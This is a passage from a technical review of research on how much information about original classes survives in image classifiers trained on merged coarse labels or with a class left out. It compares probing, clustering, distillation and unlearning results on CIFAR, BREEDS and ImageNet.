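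CLP reached more than 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set, which was comparable to a probe fitted with the true labels and nearly matched the full-label reference. For that reference, Yang and colleagues used the highest test accuracy that ResNet-18 achieved on the original labels with the same training settings, so the comparison slightly favours the reference.

The coarse label alone allows at most 50% accuracy. To reach 93% overall, the probe must have chosen the right member in at least 93% of the cases where it found the right pair.

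One could object that an ordinary probe learned the distinction from its 50,000 labels. In CLP, the coarse labels only narrow each photograph down to two classes, so the choice between those two has to come from the hidden values. For CLP to succeed, the original classes must also be the most prominent division within each coarse label, because k-means would split a group by background colour or object size if those differences were larger. CLP is therefore a more demanding test than checking whether a linear rule can separate the classes. A failure would be harder to interpret, because two classes can be linearly separable in a direction that the clustering misses.

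Choosing the best matching between clusters and classes uses the test labels, but this can raise the measured accuracy only slightly. Each pair of classes has two possible matchings and 2,000 test photographs. If the clusters were unrelated to the classes, picking the better matching would raise the expected accuracy within a pair from 50% to about 50.9%. One labelled training photograph per pair would usually be enough to match the clusters to the classes without the test labels.

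Choosing the best matching between clusters and class names inflates the score more when more classes are merged. Yang and colleagues also merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 by the remainder of each class number after division by 20, which puts five classes under each label. Five clusters can be matched to five names in 120 ways, and there are only 500 test photographs per label. If the clusters were meaningless, the best matching would score about 24%, instead of the 20% expected from a random matching.

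Knowing the number of classes matters more. k-means returns the number of clusters it is set to find, however many groups the data contain, so a researcher who didn't know the number would first have to estimate it. The equal class sizes in CIFAR-10 probably help too, because k-means works best with clusters of similar size. But neither advantage would by itself make the clusters match the original classes.

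*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024), a theoretical paper published a year later, seems to contradict these findings. It analyses images made of patches, where some patches show a feature shared by all images with the same coarse label and others show a feature specific to one subclass. With k subclasses, each subclass feature is about k times rarer than the shared one. The paper proves that a network trained on coarse labels learns the shared features well but can barely detect the subclass features by the end of training.

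Airplanes and dogs have no obvious feature in common, so a network that labels both correctly has to learn something about each. The proof's main assumption therefore fits pairs like these poorly, so both results can be right.

### Architectures and settings

The structure also appeared in DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, but not in VGG-18, an older one. In VGG, all three dark lines emerged at almost the same time and stayed nearly equally dark, as neural collapse predicts. Even early in training, Yang and colleagues could not tell the merged classes apart in the distance matrices. They call VGG a counterexample to some extent and do not identify the cause.

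ResNet and DenseNet have shortcut connections that carry the values of earlier layers forward, and VGG has none. This might explain the difference, but the experiments didn't test it, for instance by removing the shortcuts from ResNet.

The only evidence for VGG is distance matrices. Yang and colleagues report CLP results for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, but neither CLP nor ordinary probe results for VGG. The matrices show that merging affected VGG differently, but a probe could still separate the original classes using a gap too small to stand out in average distances.

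Even in ResNet-18, the strength of the structure varied with the learning rate and weight decay, which their paper notes but doesn't explain. Part of the reason may be that the settings differ greatly in how quickly decay shrinks weights that the loss doesn't maintain. At a constant learning rate, such weights take 20,000 steps to fall to 37% of their size in the main setting, 2,000 with the highest learning rate and strongest decay, and 20 million with the lowest and weakest. A 350-epoch run would have fewer than 20 million steps even if each step used only one photograph. But decay can shrink the gap and the scatter together, so faster decay doesn't necessarily lower probe accuracy.

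All the networks in these experiments are convolutional. The nearest recent work on vision transformers is Mehta and Bonner's *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026). They trained ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and the transformer ViT-B/16 from scratch on ImageNet with between 2 and 64 coarse labels. They made the labels by splitting the images at the median along each of the main directions of variation in a pretrained network's hidden values. Three directions give eight labels, each covering more than a hundred thousand varied images.

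They then compared the similarity between objects in the networks' hidden layers with people's similarity judgments. In all three architectures, networks trained on coarse labels agreed with people at least as well as those trained on the 1,000 original classes. In a smaller network modelled on AlexNet, training on eight labels gave better agreement for 82% of 1,854 object concepts. Coarse labels based on raw pixel statistics didn't have this benefit, so the choice of labels matters as well as their number.

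This shows that a transformer trained on very few labels can develop a rich similarity structure, but it doesn't replicate CLP. Mehta and Bonner grouped images that a pretrained network represented as similar, whereas the CIFAR-10 pairs were arbitrary. Their measure can also be high because animals, food and vehicles lie far apart, even if dog breeds are mixed together. Whether a vision transformer trained on arbitrary pairs would pass CLP is an open question.

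### What the graded scores reveal

The 50% limit applies when someone sees only the network's top label. But the network returns five scores, and two photographs with the same top label can have different labels in second place. The second-highest score may be for "cat or ship" if the photograph shows a dog that looks like a cat, and for "bird or horse" if it shows an airplane that looks like a bird. Someone who sees all five scores might therefore choose between dog and airplane more accurately than by chance.

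Fitting the ten-way probe to the scores z = Wh + b instead of to h would measure this directly. Any linear rule a·z equals (Wᵀa)·h plus a constant, so such a probe could use only the few directions that the head uses. Comparing its accuracy with that of a probe on all 512 values would show how much of the distinction is available only outside those directions. Yang and colleagues don't report this comparison. The closest evidence comes from distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher".

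Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two labels, one for airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the other for dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The two probabilities sum to one, so the graded scores contain only one independent number per photograph. They point out that as the number of classes grows, the information in a label grows with the logarithm of that number, while the information in the graded scores grows in proportion to it. Merging therefore removes much of what a student network could learn from the scores.

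Their teacher, a ResNet-20, reached 94.3% accuracy on the two labels. Training the same network on all ten classes and then adding up its outputs for each label gave 95.6%. Müller and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra label information, although *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* suggests that the mixed grouping matters too.

To get more information from the teacher, they gave it ten outputs, five for each label, and computed the loss on the summed probabilities for each label, as FALCON later did. This loss does not depend on how the probability is divided among a label's five outputs. Even so, when outputs were matched to class names in the best way, the largest output identified the original class in 39.3% of the test photographs. Always knowing the correct label and guessing at random among its five classes would give 20%.

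That score may understate how well the hidden layer separated the classes. The network tended to leave some outputs unused. The entropy of its output use was 1.87 bits, equivalent to using about 3.7 outputs equally often. A network that used only four outputs could correctly label images from at most four of the ten classes, which would limit its accuracy to 40%.

Müller and colleagues therefore added a second loss that pushes the score lists of different photographs apart. For a batch of n photographs it is

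L_aux = (1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(vᵢ·vⱼ / T) − 1/T − log n

where vᵢ is the normalised list of ten scores for photograph i and T is a temperature. The entropy of output use rose to 3.19 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, and accuracy on the original classes rose to 64.6%. Accuracy on the two labels stayed at 94.2%. Most of the remaining errors confused cats, birds and deer. For comparison, the best method at the time for clustering CIFAR-10 without any labels reached 57.6%.

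The added loss contains no class names, but it rewards differences between photographs that share a label. The 64.6% therefore reflects both the two labels and the added loss, while the 39.3% is closer to the effect of merging alone. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 93% from CLP, because each label here covers five classes instead of two and the answer comes from the output instead of a probe.

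The same teacher design also separated groups that no one had chosen in advance. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Müller and colleagues trained a network to predict only whether a face was labelled male or female, with ten outputs for each label. Some of the outputs responded mainly to blond faces. Outputs like these divide a label by whatever differences are prominent, which may not be the ones a researcher wants to recover.

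In another experiment, they trained a teacher to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, again with five outputs per group. They then gave a student only the relative probabilities within each group, with all information about the choice between groups removed. The student still learned to tell the groups apart with an error of 2.06%, compared with 1.57% for a student trained on the two group labels. One possible explanation is that, for a familiar digit, the teacher's relative probabilities are more concentrated within the digit's own group than within the other.

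Later work compared the teacher's scores with its hidden values directly. In *Linear Projections of Teacher Embeddings for Few-Class Distillation*, Loo, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2024) merged the classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into two labels by whether the class number was odd or even. Their method, LELP, leaves the teacher unchanged and extracts extra information from its penultimate layer.

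1. Collect the hidden lists of all training images with one label.
2. Remove the part of each list that lies in the directions the head uses, because the teacher's scores already contain that information.
3. Find the directions in which the remaining values vary most, and rotate these directions at random among themselves to spread the variation more evenly.
4. Use each image's position along these directions to divide its label's probability into several parts, and train the student to reproduce the parts.

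If the remaining directions help the student, they must contain useful information that the graded scores lack. The table gives accuracy on the two merged labels for ResNet-56 students with a ResNet-92 teacher.

| What the student learned from | CIFAR-10, odd or even | CIFAR-100, odd or even |
|---|---|---|
| The two labels only | 95.4% | 74.8% |
| The teacher's graded scores | 95.8% | 72.9% |
| k-means clusters of hidden values | 95.8% | 77.0% |
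| t-SNE and k-means, as in CLP | 95.9% | 77.4% |
| LELP | 96.7% | 79.9% |
| The original classes | 97.2% | 86.4% |

On CIFAR-100, the student did seven points better with the hidden values than with the graded scores. The difference on CIFAR-10 was only one point, but there was also much less room for improvement. The scores alone gave worse results than ordinary labels on CIFAR-100, perhaps because the distilled students received no true labels and so also learned the teacher's mistakes.

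The useful variation was concentrated in a fairly small share of the layer's directions. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, LELP's accuracy stopped improving at about 32 directions per label, out of 256 in the layer. With randomly chosen directions, accuracy kept rising slightly up to 256.

Loo and colleagues found that the clustering step in CLP works better in some settings than in others. When both teacher and student were MobileNets, a family of small convolutional networks, clustering with t-SNE and k-means gave 91.2% on CIFAR-10, less than the 92.8% from the graded scores. They caution that the original classes may not be linearly separable in a teacher's hidden layer.

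These accuracies measure how well the student predicts the two merged labels, so they show that the hidden values contain useful extra information, but not that this information matches the original classes. In one case, it apparently included more than the original classes. With a ResNet-92 teacher and a MobileNet student, LELP reached 94.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with about 93% for a student trained on the original classes. Loo and colleagues suggest that the teacher had learned structure that the ten CIFAR-10 labels don't describe.

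## Experiments that merge similar classes

In practice, a coarse label usually groups things that look alike, such as breeds of dog or kinds of vehicle. The arbitrary pairs in Coarse CIFAR-10 don't represent that case well. Yang and colleagues therefore also trained ResNet-18 on the 20 official coarse labels of CIFAR-100, each covering five related classes, and compared it with a network trained on 20 random groupings.

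With the official labels, the penultimate layer separated some original classes and mixed others. Under the label "vehicles 1", bicycles mixed with motorcycles, but both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Under "non-insect invertebrates", crabs mixed with lobsters, and the other three classes were easier to tell apart. With random groupings, the five classes under a label separated much better.

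Yang and colleagues judged this by eye from t-SNE maps. Two classes that overlap on such a map probably share many near neighbours, but a linear classifier might still separate them along a direction that adds little to the distances between images. The maps therefore don't show that a probe would confuse bicycles with motorcycles.

Their synthetic data illustrate the difference. They drew the means of two similar clusters around a common centre, with variance τ² in each of 512 dimensions, and added noise of variance 1 in each dimension. The hidden layer showed two distinct groups only when τ² was large enough. In the input, the average squared distance between points in different clusters is (1 + τ²) times the average squared distance between points in the same cluster. At τ² = 1/16 this ratio is only 1.06, so average distances barely reveal the two clusters. The two means are still typically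 eight noise standard deviations apart, so the best linear rule on the raw input would be right 99.997% of the time.

### Natural and shuffled hierarchies

Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, measured recovery on full-sized photographs. They used BREEDS, a set of benchmarks with ImageNet classes in a hierarchy adapted from WordNet, a database of word meanings. BREEDS groups classes only if they share visual features, unlike WordNet, which groups umbrellas and roofs as "coverings".

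The entity-13 benchmark has 13 broad labels, including "bird", "furniture" and "wheeled vehicle". Living-17 has 17 narrower ones, such as "bear" and "spider", and nonliving-26 has 26. In the versions that Nguyen and Kornblith used, every label covers four ImageNet classes. For example, "bear" covers sloth bears, black bears, polar bears and brown bears.

They also made a shuffled version of entity-13, which randomly assigns its 52 original classes to the 13 labels, again four to a label. The photographs stay the same, with about 67,600 for training, and only the grouping of classes under labels changes.

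1. Train a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 or a ViT-B (a vision transformer) on the coarse labels only.
2. Run the validation photographs through the network, store the values of one layer, and scale each list to length one.
3. Within each coarse label, start with every photograph as its own cluster and keep merging clusters. At each step, choose the merger that adds least to the total squared distance from the cluster means (Ward's method).
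4. Stop at four clusters, or at a multiple of four up to 40 to allow for groups finer than ImageNet's classes.
5. Compare the clusters with the original classes.

Their main score was adjusted mutual information (AMI). In its usual form, for clusters U and original classes V, it is

AMI = (I(U,V) − E[I]) / (½[H(U) + H(V)] − E[I])

I(U,V) is the mutual information, Σ p(u,v) log( p(u,v) / [p(u)p(v)] ), where p(u,v) is the share of photographs in both cluster u and class v. H is the entropy, −Σ p log p, and E[I] is the mutual information expected from random clusters of the same sizes. An AMI of 0 means the clusters match the classes only as well as expected by chance, and 1 means they match perfectly.

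A second score, purity, is the share of photographs that belong to the most common class in their cluster. With 50 validation photographs per class, even four equal clusters formed at random would score about 31%. In a preliminary test on the penultimate layer of VGG-16, purity was 36.8% on entity-13, 36.4% on living-17 and 37.7% on nonliving-26, so the naturally merged classes barely formed clusters in that layer.

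In the main comparison, AMI stayed low but above zero throughout the networks trained on entity-13. Shuffling the labels raised AMI across the layers of both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, with the largest gains near the output. Nguyen and Kornblith show these scores only in a plot, but they give figures for accuracy on the 13 coarse labels, which fell with shuffling.

| Network | Accuracy on entity-13 labels | Accuracy on shuffled labels |
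|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| VGG-16 | 86.3% | 76.5% |
| ViT-B | 81.3% | 72.6% |

The shuffled labels were harder to predict, yet the original classes under them were easier to recover.

Part of that gain may arise because shuffling makes the clustering task easier, whatever effect merging has on training. After shuffling, the algorithm often has to separate birds from furniture instead of one kind of bird from another, which is easier in almost any representation. To control for this, one could train a network on all 52 classes and cluster its hidden values within the natural groups and within the shuffled ones. The drop from those scores would show how much each kind of merging reduces the separation between classes. Nguyen and Kornblith don't report this test, and the comparison of official and random labels on CIFAR-100 has the same weakness.

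### Shared features or separate ones

Nguyen and Kornblith describe two ways a network can learn a merged label. It can learn only the features that all the classes under the label share, such as feathers and beaks for "bird". Or it can learn separate features for each class and combine them into one answer. They suggest that the network uses whichever method is simpler for the data. Shared features suffice for a natural label such as "bird", but a label that covers four unrelated classes, including a bird and a chair, may have no shared features.

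*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* makes the same argument about coarse accuracy. The assumptions behind *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* also fit natural labels, so those labels are a fair test of its prediction that class features stay barely detectable.

The clustering results are consistent with these two accounts but aren't direct measurements of the features. AMI could also be low if the network had separate features for polar bears and brown bears that had little effect on distances. And since AMI was above zero on entity-13, shared features probably don't fully explain the results even for natural labels.

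The order in which networks learn may explain part of the contrast. *Hypernym Bias* found that networks trained on all the original classes separate broad groups first and finer classes later. When the coarse labels are the broad groups, a network can fit them before it has learned much about the finer classes, and the gradient then shrinks. Random labels can combine classes from different broad groups, such as dogs and airplanes. A network that separates animals from vehicles early in training will also separate these two classes, even though they share a label. This explanation agrees with the order Yang and colleagues saw in Coarse CIFAR-10, where the original classes formed before the merged pairs drew together. It remains a conjecture for networks trained on coarse labels, because the *Hypernym Bias* finding comes from networks trained on the full labels.

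Longer training did not erase the distinctions between the original classes in the shuffled experiment. In VGG-16, AMI hardly changed in most layers after epoch 100 of 400, and it kept rising in the fully connected layers near the output. By contrast, Xue and colleagues found that accuracy on the original classes fell late in training, but they used a contrastive loss and the natural labels of CIFAR-100.

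### Differences between architectures

In ResNet-50, AMI tended to rise with depth and peaked at the end of the network. In VGG-16, it peaked at the first of three fully connected layers, one layer before the penultimate layer. Yang and colleagues examined only the penultimate layer, which may help explain why they found no trace of the merged classes in VGG-18. Nguyen and Kornblith added batch normalisation to VGG-16, which moved the peak to an earlier layer but did not raise it.

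ViT-B's highest AMI was lower than ResNet-50's, and on the shuffled labels it was also lower than VGG-16's. In Nguyen and Kornblith's results, ViT-B was also less accurate than ResNet-50, by 11 points on entity-13 and 16 points on the shuffled labels, although they describe the comparison as one with ResNets that perform similarly. A network that learned the coarse task less well may have poorer features overall, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the transformer architecture.

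### What a probe can find that clustering misses

Nguyen and Kornblith also fitted linear probes for the 52 original classes to each layer of the ResNet-50 trained on shuffled labels. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth. AMI and purity also rose overall, but they fluctuated from layer to layer, even within the same block. The ResNet-50 trained on the natural labels showed a similar pattern.

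In an invented example, two classes that share a label differ by 1 on average in the first coordinate of a layer, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The second coordinate tracks background brightness, which is unrelated to class and has standard deviation s. A probe that uses only the first coordinate can separate the classes almost perfectly.

Clustering algorithms don't use labels, so they can't favor the coordinate that separates the classes. Both k-means and Ward's method try to keep the squared distances between points and their cluster means small. Splitting the photographs by class reduces the average squared distance by 0.25, and splitting them at the middle of the brightness range reduces it by 2s²/π. When s exceeds about 0.63, the brightness split gives the larger reduction, and each cluster contains both classes in equal numbers. AMI is then about zero, although the best probe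 still classifies more than 99.9% of the photographs correctly.

If the next layer shrinks the brightness coordinate, the clusters will match the classes again, although a linear rule could extract the distinction equally well before and after. Any invertible linear change to a layer does not affect the accuracy of the best linear rule, but it can completely rearrange the clusters. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest learning a linear transformation of the hidden values before clustering them, which might make the clusters less sensitive to such changes.

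Some of the steady rise in the probe's score may also reflect better separation of the coarse labels, because the probe chose among all 52 classes, while the clustering was done within each coarse label. A four-way probe within each label would have been more comparable to the clustering scores.

The choice of loss or regulariser can also improve clustering without improving the accuracy of linear classifiers. Earlier work compared nine losses and regularisers for training on ImageNet and found that plain softmax cross-entropy gave the best accuracy for linear classifiers on other datasets. When Nguyen and Kornblith clustered the hidden values of the same networks, alternatives such as dropout, label smoothing and a sigmoid loss sometimes did better than softmax cross-entropy, especially on photographs of cat and dog breeds.

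Clusters also varied between training runs. Nguyen and Kornblith trained each network three times from different random starts and compared the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of photographs belongs together, corrected for chance. The AMI curves of the three runs were nearly the same, but for most layers the clusters had little in common. The exception was the last few layers of networks trained on shuffled labels, where AMI was also high.

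The exception is expected, because clusters that match the original classes must also match one another. The low agreement elsewhere is more informative. If every network had grouped bears by background, for example, AMI would have been low but the runs would have agreed. A natural label more likely contains several weak groupings, and small differences determine which one the algorithm finds. A single clustering of such a label is therefore weak evidence of how the network divides it.

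### Probes after training on natural labels

Clustering scores can understate how well the distinctions between merged classes survive, so methods that use the original labels are also useful. In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained a small vision transformer on coarse labels for 600 epochs, froze it and fitted a linear probe for the original classes to its final layer of 128 values. They used two coarse labels for CIFAR-10 (six animals and four vehicles) and the 20 official coarse labels for CIFAR-100. They sorted the 200 classes of TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, into 67 groups.

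In *Grafit* (2020), Touvron, Sablayrolles and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the official labels of CIFAR-100 and on 127 coarse labels for ImageNet. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier instead of a probe. It compares a test photograph's hidden activations with those of all the training photographs and takes a vote among the original classes of the closest matches.

When coarse labels cover different numbers of classes, the floor for recovery is the coarse accuracy times the number of coarse labels, divided by the number of original classes. The last column of the table gives this floor for a coarse accuracy of 100%, so the true floors are somewhat lower. All the networks in the table were trained on coarse labels with ordinary cross-entropy. The linear-probe scores come from Chen and colleagues, and the nearest-neighbour scores come from Touvron and colleagues.

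| Dataset | Coarse labels | Original classes | Method | Accuracy on original classes | Highest possible floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | Linear probe | 71.1% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | Linear probe | 54.2% | 20% |
| TinyImageNet | 67 | 200 | Linear probe | 44.4% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | Nearest neighbours | 71.8% | 20% |
| ImageNet | 127 | 1,000 | Nearest neighbours | 54.7% | 12.7% |

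All five scores are above the floor, so networks trained on natural labels keep a good deal of information about the original classes. That is more than one would expect from the prediction that class features would be barely detectable.

Scores also depend heavily on the training recipe. For CIFAR-100 with nearest neighbours, Touvron and colleagues quote an earlier cross-entropy baseline of 54.2%. Their own baseline used a stronger optimisation procedure and reached 71.8%. On ImageNet, the corresponding scores were 48.1% and 54.7%. A low score from a single recipe therefore can't be attributed entirely to merging the classes.

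The results differ even more for supervised contrastive training. Chen and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy on the original classes of CIFAR-100 after training with coarse labels, while Xue and colleagues measured 26.1% with the same coarse labels. Chen and colleagues combined the contrastive loss with cross-entropy and used a transformer, dropout and label smoothing, while Xue and colleagues used ResNet-18. Neither experiment shows which of these differences caused the gap in accuracy.

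With the contrastive loss, the networks of Chen and colleagues reached 67.5% accuracy when they trained on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, about 11 points higher than with coarse labels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.9% with full labels and 51.8% with the two coarse labels, a drop of 39 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the larger drop on CIFAR-10 to its smaller number of coarse labels, which makes it easier for the classes to collapse.

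On CIFAR-100, the contrastive network identified the coarse label in 77.2% of cases. If the probe identified the coarse label equally often, then when it got the label right, it also picked the right class within it about 73% of the time (56.1/77.2), compared with 20% by chance.

Recovery was much lower for some closely related classes. Chen and colleagues also tested coarse-to-fine transfer on two other datasets, where cross-entropy networks scored 8.2% on Caltech-UCSD Birds (bird species) and 14.9% on Stanford Dogs (dog breeds). They report no full-label reference for either dataset, so the scores could reflect the difficulty of the classes as much as the coarse labels.

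### Adding information that the labels lack

Both groups tried to improve recovery without using the original labels in training. Chen and colleagues added a loss term that pushes apart images with the same coarse label and pulls together altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10, this raised probe accuracy from 51.8% to 77.1%. When they left out the altered copies, accuracy fell to 41.7%, below the 51.8% reached without the extra term. Spreading images out within a label is therefore not enough, as the theory of contrastive losses also implies. The altered copies seem to help by training the network to recognize which changes to an image leave its content the same.

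The full method, THANOS, reached 79.1% on CIFAR-10 and 65.0% on CIFAR-100. It joins the transformer's values to those of a second network trained to reconstruct the photographs, so its scores don't measure what training on coarse labels preserves.

Grafit, Touvron and colleagues' method, combines a loss suited to nearest-neighbour classification with one that makes the representations of altered copies of an image similar. With merged ImageNet labels, the neighbour loss alone raised nearest-neighbour accuracy only from 54.7% to 55.4%, while the combination reached 69.1%. Most of the gain came from comparing copies of the same image. Grafit reached 79.6% when trained on ImageNet's usual labels, so merging still reduced its accuracy by about ten points.

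Touvron and colleagues also ranked all the photographs by similarity to a query photograph and measured how close to the top those from the query's original class came. On CIFAR-100, a competing method that trains a network on cluster assignments classified 72.5% of photographs correctly by their nearest neighbours but scored only 23.0% on the ranking. Plain cross-entropy scored 71.8% by nearest neighbours and 42.5% on the ranking. A photograph's nearest neighbours can therefore belong to the right class while many other members of that class lie far away, which is another way for a class to be recoverable without forming a single cluster.

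Much of the recovery can come from sources other than the coarse labels, as in the FALCON method of Grcić and colleagues, which starts from a network pretrained without any labels. On living-17, FALCON identified the original class of 71.8% of test photographs, compared with 86.3% for a network trained on the original labels. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 59.6% with the coarse labels and 51.0% without them. Accuracy fell to 22.9% when Grcić and colleagues kept the coarse labels but removed the terms for confident predictions and for agreement between neighbouring images. This is close to the accuracy of guessing among the classes that share the correct coarse label.

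A second grouping of the same classes also helped FALCON. Grcić and colleagues labelled half of the CIFAR-100 training photographs with the official groups and the other half with a different set of 20 groups. Training on one half gave 56.0%, training on the other gave 56.6%, and training on both gave 61.5%. Part of the gain came from having twice as many photographs, but using both groupings still helped when they kept the number equal. Two classes that share a label in one grouping may have different labels in the other, so training with the second grouping rewards some of the distinctions that the first leaves out.

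## Experiments that leave a class out of training

When labels are merged, photographs of every original class are still in the training set and affect the network's weights. Leaving a class out of training removes the influence of its photographs.

Machine unlearning research offers the cleanest data on classes left out of training. Researchers retrain a reference network without one class, using the original network's architecture and training recipe, so only the missing class distinguishes the two. Most other tests on unfamiliar classes move the network to a new dataset, which also changes the style of the photographs and the number of classes.

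Yong and colleagues dropped airplanes from CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 on the other nine classes. They did this ten times with different random seeds and kept an eleventh network aside as a check. The ten runs took just under an hour on one A100 graphics processor.

### A network that never saw an airplane

The retrained network's output accuracy on airplanes is 0% by construction. A linear probe on its penultimate layer classified 45.1% of the airplanes correctly, compared with 98.2% for a probe on the original network. Yong and colleagues conclude that airplanes are no longer linearly separable from the other classes after retraining.

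The probe's score of 45.14% is above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the probe did find something. Yong and colleagues fitted it to the full training set and scored it on the forget set, which they define as part of that training set, so the score doesn't measure accuracy on held-out images. The score is consistent with this, since 45.14% of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training airplanes is exactly 2,257, whereas accuracy on its 1,000 test airplanes would have to be a multiple of 0.1%. Fitting and scoring on the same photographs tends to raise a score, so it doesn't explain why this one is low.

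The probe missed more than half of the airplanes, but it rarely labelled anything else as an airplane. It classified 98.26% of the 45,000 photographs from the nine kept classes correctly, so it mislabelled at most 783 of them as airplanes. At least 74% of the photographs it labelled as airplanes were therefore airplanes. A larger constant for the airplane row would have caught more airplanes but added some errors on the kept classes.

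Training the probe too briefly could produce this pattern. Yong and colleagues trained it for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001. If they used batches of 128 photographs, as they did for the network, that is about 3,900 steps. Without momentum, each probe weight would then move by 3.9 times its average gradient. That is enough for the kept classes, which the network has already been trained to separate. The network has not been trained to group airplanes together, and the directions that distinguish them may be weak, so the probe may need larger weights and many more steps to identify them. The high score on the kept classes is therefore not evidence that the probe's airplane weights had finished training. Training the probe until its loss stopped falling would show how much of the 53-point drop comes from the network.

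Dropping the class did change the hidden layer. Yong and colleagues compared networks with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks find the same pairs of photographs similar:

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

X and Y hold the centred hidden lists of the same photographs in the two networks, one photograph per row. The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two similarity matrices and adds up the products. A value of 1 means the matrices agree up to scale. On airplanes, the penultimate layers of two retrained networks typically scored between 0.78 and 0.84, while the original network scored 0.58 against the retrained ones.

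However, the original network still scored about 0.9 in three earlier layers. Leaving airplanes out of training thus mainly affected the penultimate layer, where training draws photographs with the same label together. Earlier layers might separate airplanes about as well in both networks, but Yong and colleagues probed only the penultimate layer.

### Dropping each class in turn

Dehghani and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, leaving out each of the ten classes in turn. Their probe scores are all multiples of 0.1%, as expected with 1,000 test photographs per class. The table compares these scores with the output accuracy of the original network, trained on all ten classes.

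| Dropped class | Original network, output | Retrained network, probe | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 95.1% | 80.1% | 15.0 |
| Automobile | 97.9% | 76.6% | 21.3 |
| Bird | 92.5% | 79.1% | 13.4 |
| Cat | 89.0% | 77.4% | 11.6 |
| Deer | 95.6% | 86.4% | 9.2 |
| Dog | 91.4% | 69.4% | 22.0 |
| Frog | 96.3% | 83.6% | 12.7 |
| Horse | 95.6% | 83.4% | 12.2 |
| Ship | 97.3% | 78.2% | 19.1 |
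| Truck | 95.8% | 84.4% | 11.4 |

For airplanes, the probe reached 80.1%, 35 points more than the 45.1% that Yong and colleagues reported with the same dataset and architecture. The choice of photographs can't explain the gap, since it should have favoured the lower score. The short fit is the most likely cause, although the two groups also trained their networks differently. Either way, 45.1% is a poor estimate of what a linear rule can extract about a class that ResNet-18 wasn't trained on.

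On average, the probe scored 79.9%, about 15 points below the original network's output. The gap was similar for the Swin-T transformers that Dehghani and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, where probes averaged about 66% and original outputs about 83%. In both architectures, networks that had not been trained on the class still provided most of what a linear rule needs to recognise it.

The losses were largest for dogs, automobiles and ships. Each resembles a kept class, but that does not seem to fully explain the pattern. When dogs are left out, training does not reward features that tell dogs from cats. The same is true when cats are left out, yet cats lost only 11.6 points. Similarly, trucks lost about half as much as automobiles. Each score comes from a single network, so some of these differences may not appear in another training run.

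The CIFAR-100 results show no clear loss from leaving a class out of training. For nine of the dropped classes, the probe on the retrained ResNet-18 scored between 71% and 85%, averaging 79.9%, while the original network's output averaged 78.2%. Each class has 100 test photographs, so a single score has a sampling error of about four points, and the probe's small advantage means little. Gao and colleagues found a larger advantage. One possible explanation is that the probe favoured the dropped class.

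There is also reason to expect probes to recover an omitted class well on CIFAR-100, because the 99 remaining classes include similar ones. A network trained without bowls must still separate bottles, cans, cups and plates, and features that describe rims and curved sides may be enough to identify bowls too. CIFAR-10 has far fewer similar classes.

### Recognition by elimination

A probe can also name a dropped class without any feature that is specific to it. Suppose that one hidden coordinate h separates two kept classes, which lie at −1 and +1, and that photographs of the dropped class land at 0. A probe could use these three scores:

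- −10h for the kept class at −1
- 10h for the kept class at +1
- 5 for the dropped class, whatever the value of h

At h = 0 the scores are 0, 0 and 5, so the dropped class has the highest score. At h = 1 they are −10, 10 and 5, so one of the kept classes does. The probe classifies all three classes correctly, although the coordinate encodes only the difference between the two kept ones. It can identify the dropped class because images of that class don't move the coordinate far toward either kept class.

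The same thing can happen in 512 dimensions if photographs of the dropped class fall near the average of the kept classes. When airplane is the only class dropped, any photograph that belongs to none of the nine kept classes must be an airplane. A ten-way probe therefore can't distinguish a network that represents wings from one that merely responds weakly to unfamiliar photographs.

A two-way probe for "airplane or not" would be more informative. Its single flat boundary cannot cut off a point that lies in the middle of the others, so it would fail in the example with one coordinate. Another test would be to leave two classes out of the classifier's training and train a probe to tell them apart, since weak responses alone wouldn't show which of the two a photograph belongs to.

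Dehghani and colleagues provide some evidence that networks can respond weakly to a removed class. They examined networks after unlearning with Bad Teacher, a method that trains a network to imitate a poor classifier on the unwanted class and a good one on the rest. When these networks assigned a photograph of the removed class to a kept class, they gave that class an average probability of 26%, compared with 96% for correctly classified photographs of kept classes. However, Bad Teacher is designed to produce low confidence on the removed class, and a network retrained without that class may respond more strongly.

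The caution that labelled examples may let a classifier build a new decision region matters most in experiments that leave a class out of training, because the retrained network's head has no region for that class.

A linear probe can recognize airplanes in new photographs only if the layer's hidden values differ between airplanes and other things. But those values may differ only because the network learned to respond to sky, metal and straight edges when it was trained on other classes. A probe accuracy of 80% therefore shows that the layer contains usable information about airplanes, but not whether the network grouped them in any way before the probe was trained. Testing a probe on an untrained network can show how much of that information the architecture supplies without training.

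### Pretrained starting weights

A reference network retrained without a class must also start from weights that were not trained on that class. Researchers often start from weights trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog. If such a network then trains on CIFAR-10 without dogs, it has still learned from many thousands of dog images. A probe for dogs may do very well even though the network's output layer has no dog class, but that result isn't evidence about a class the network never saw.

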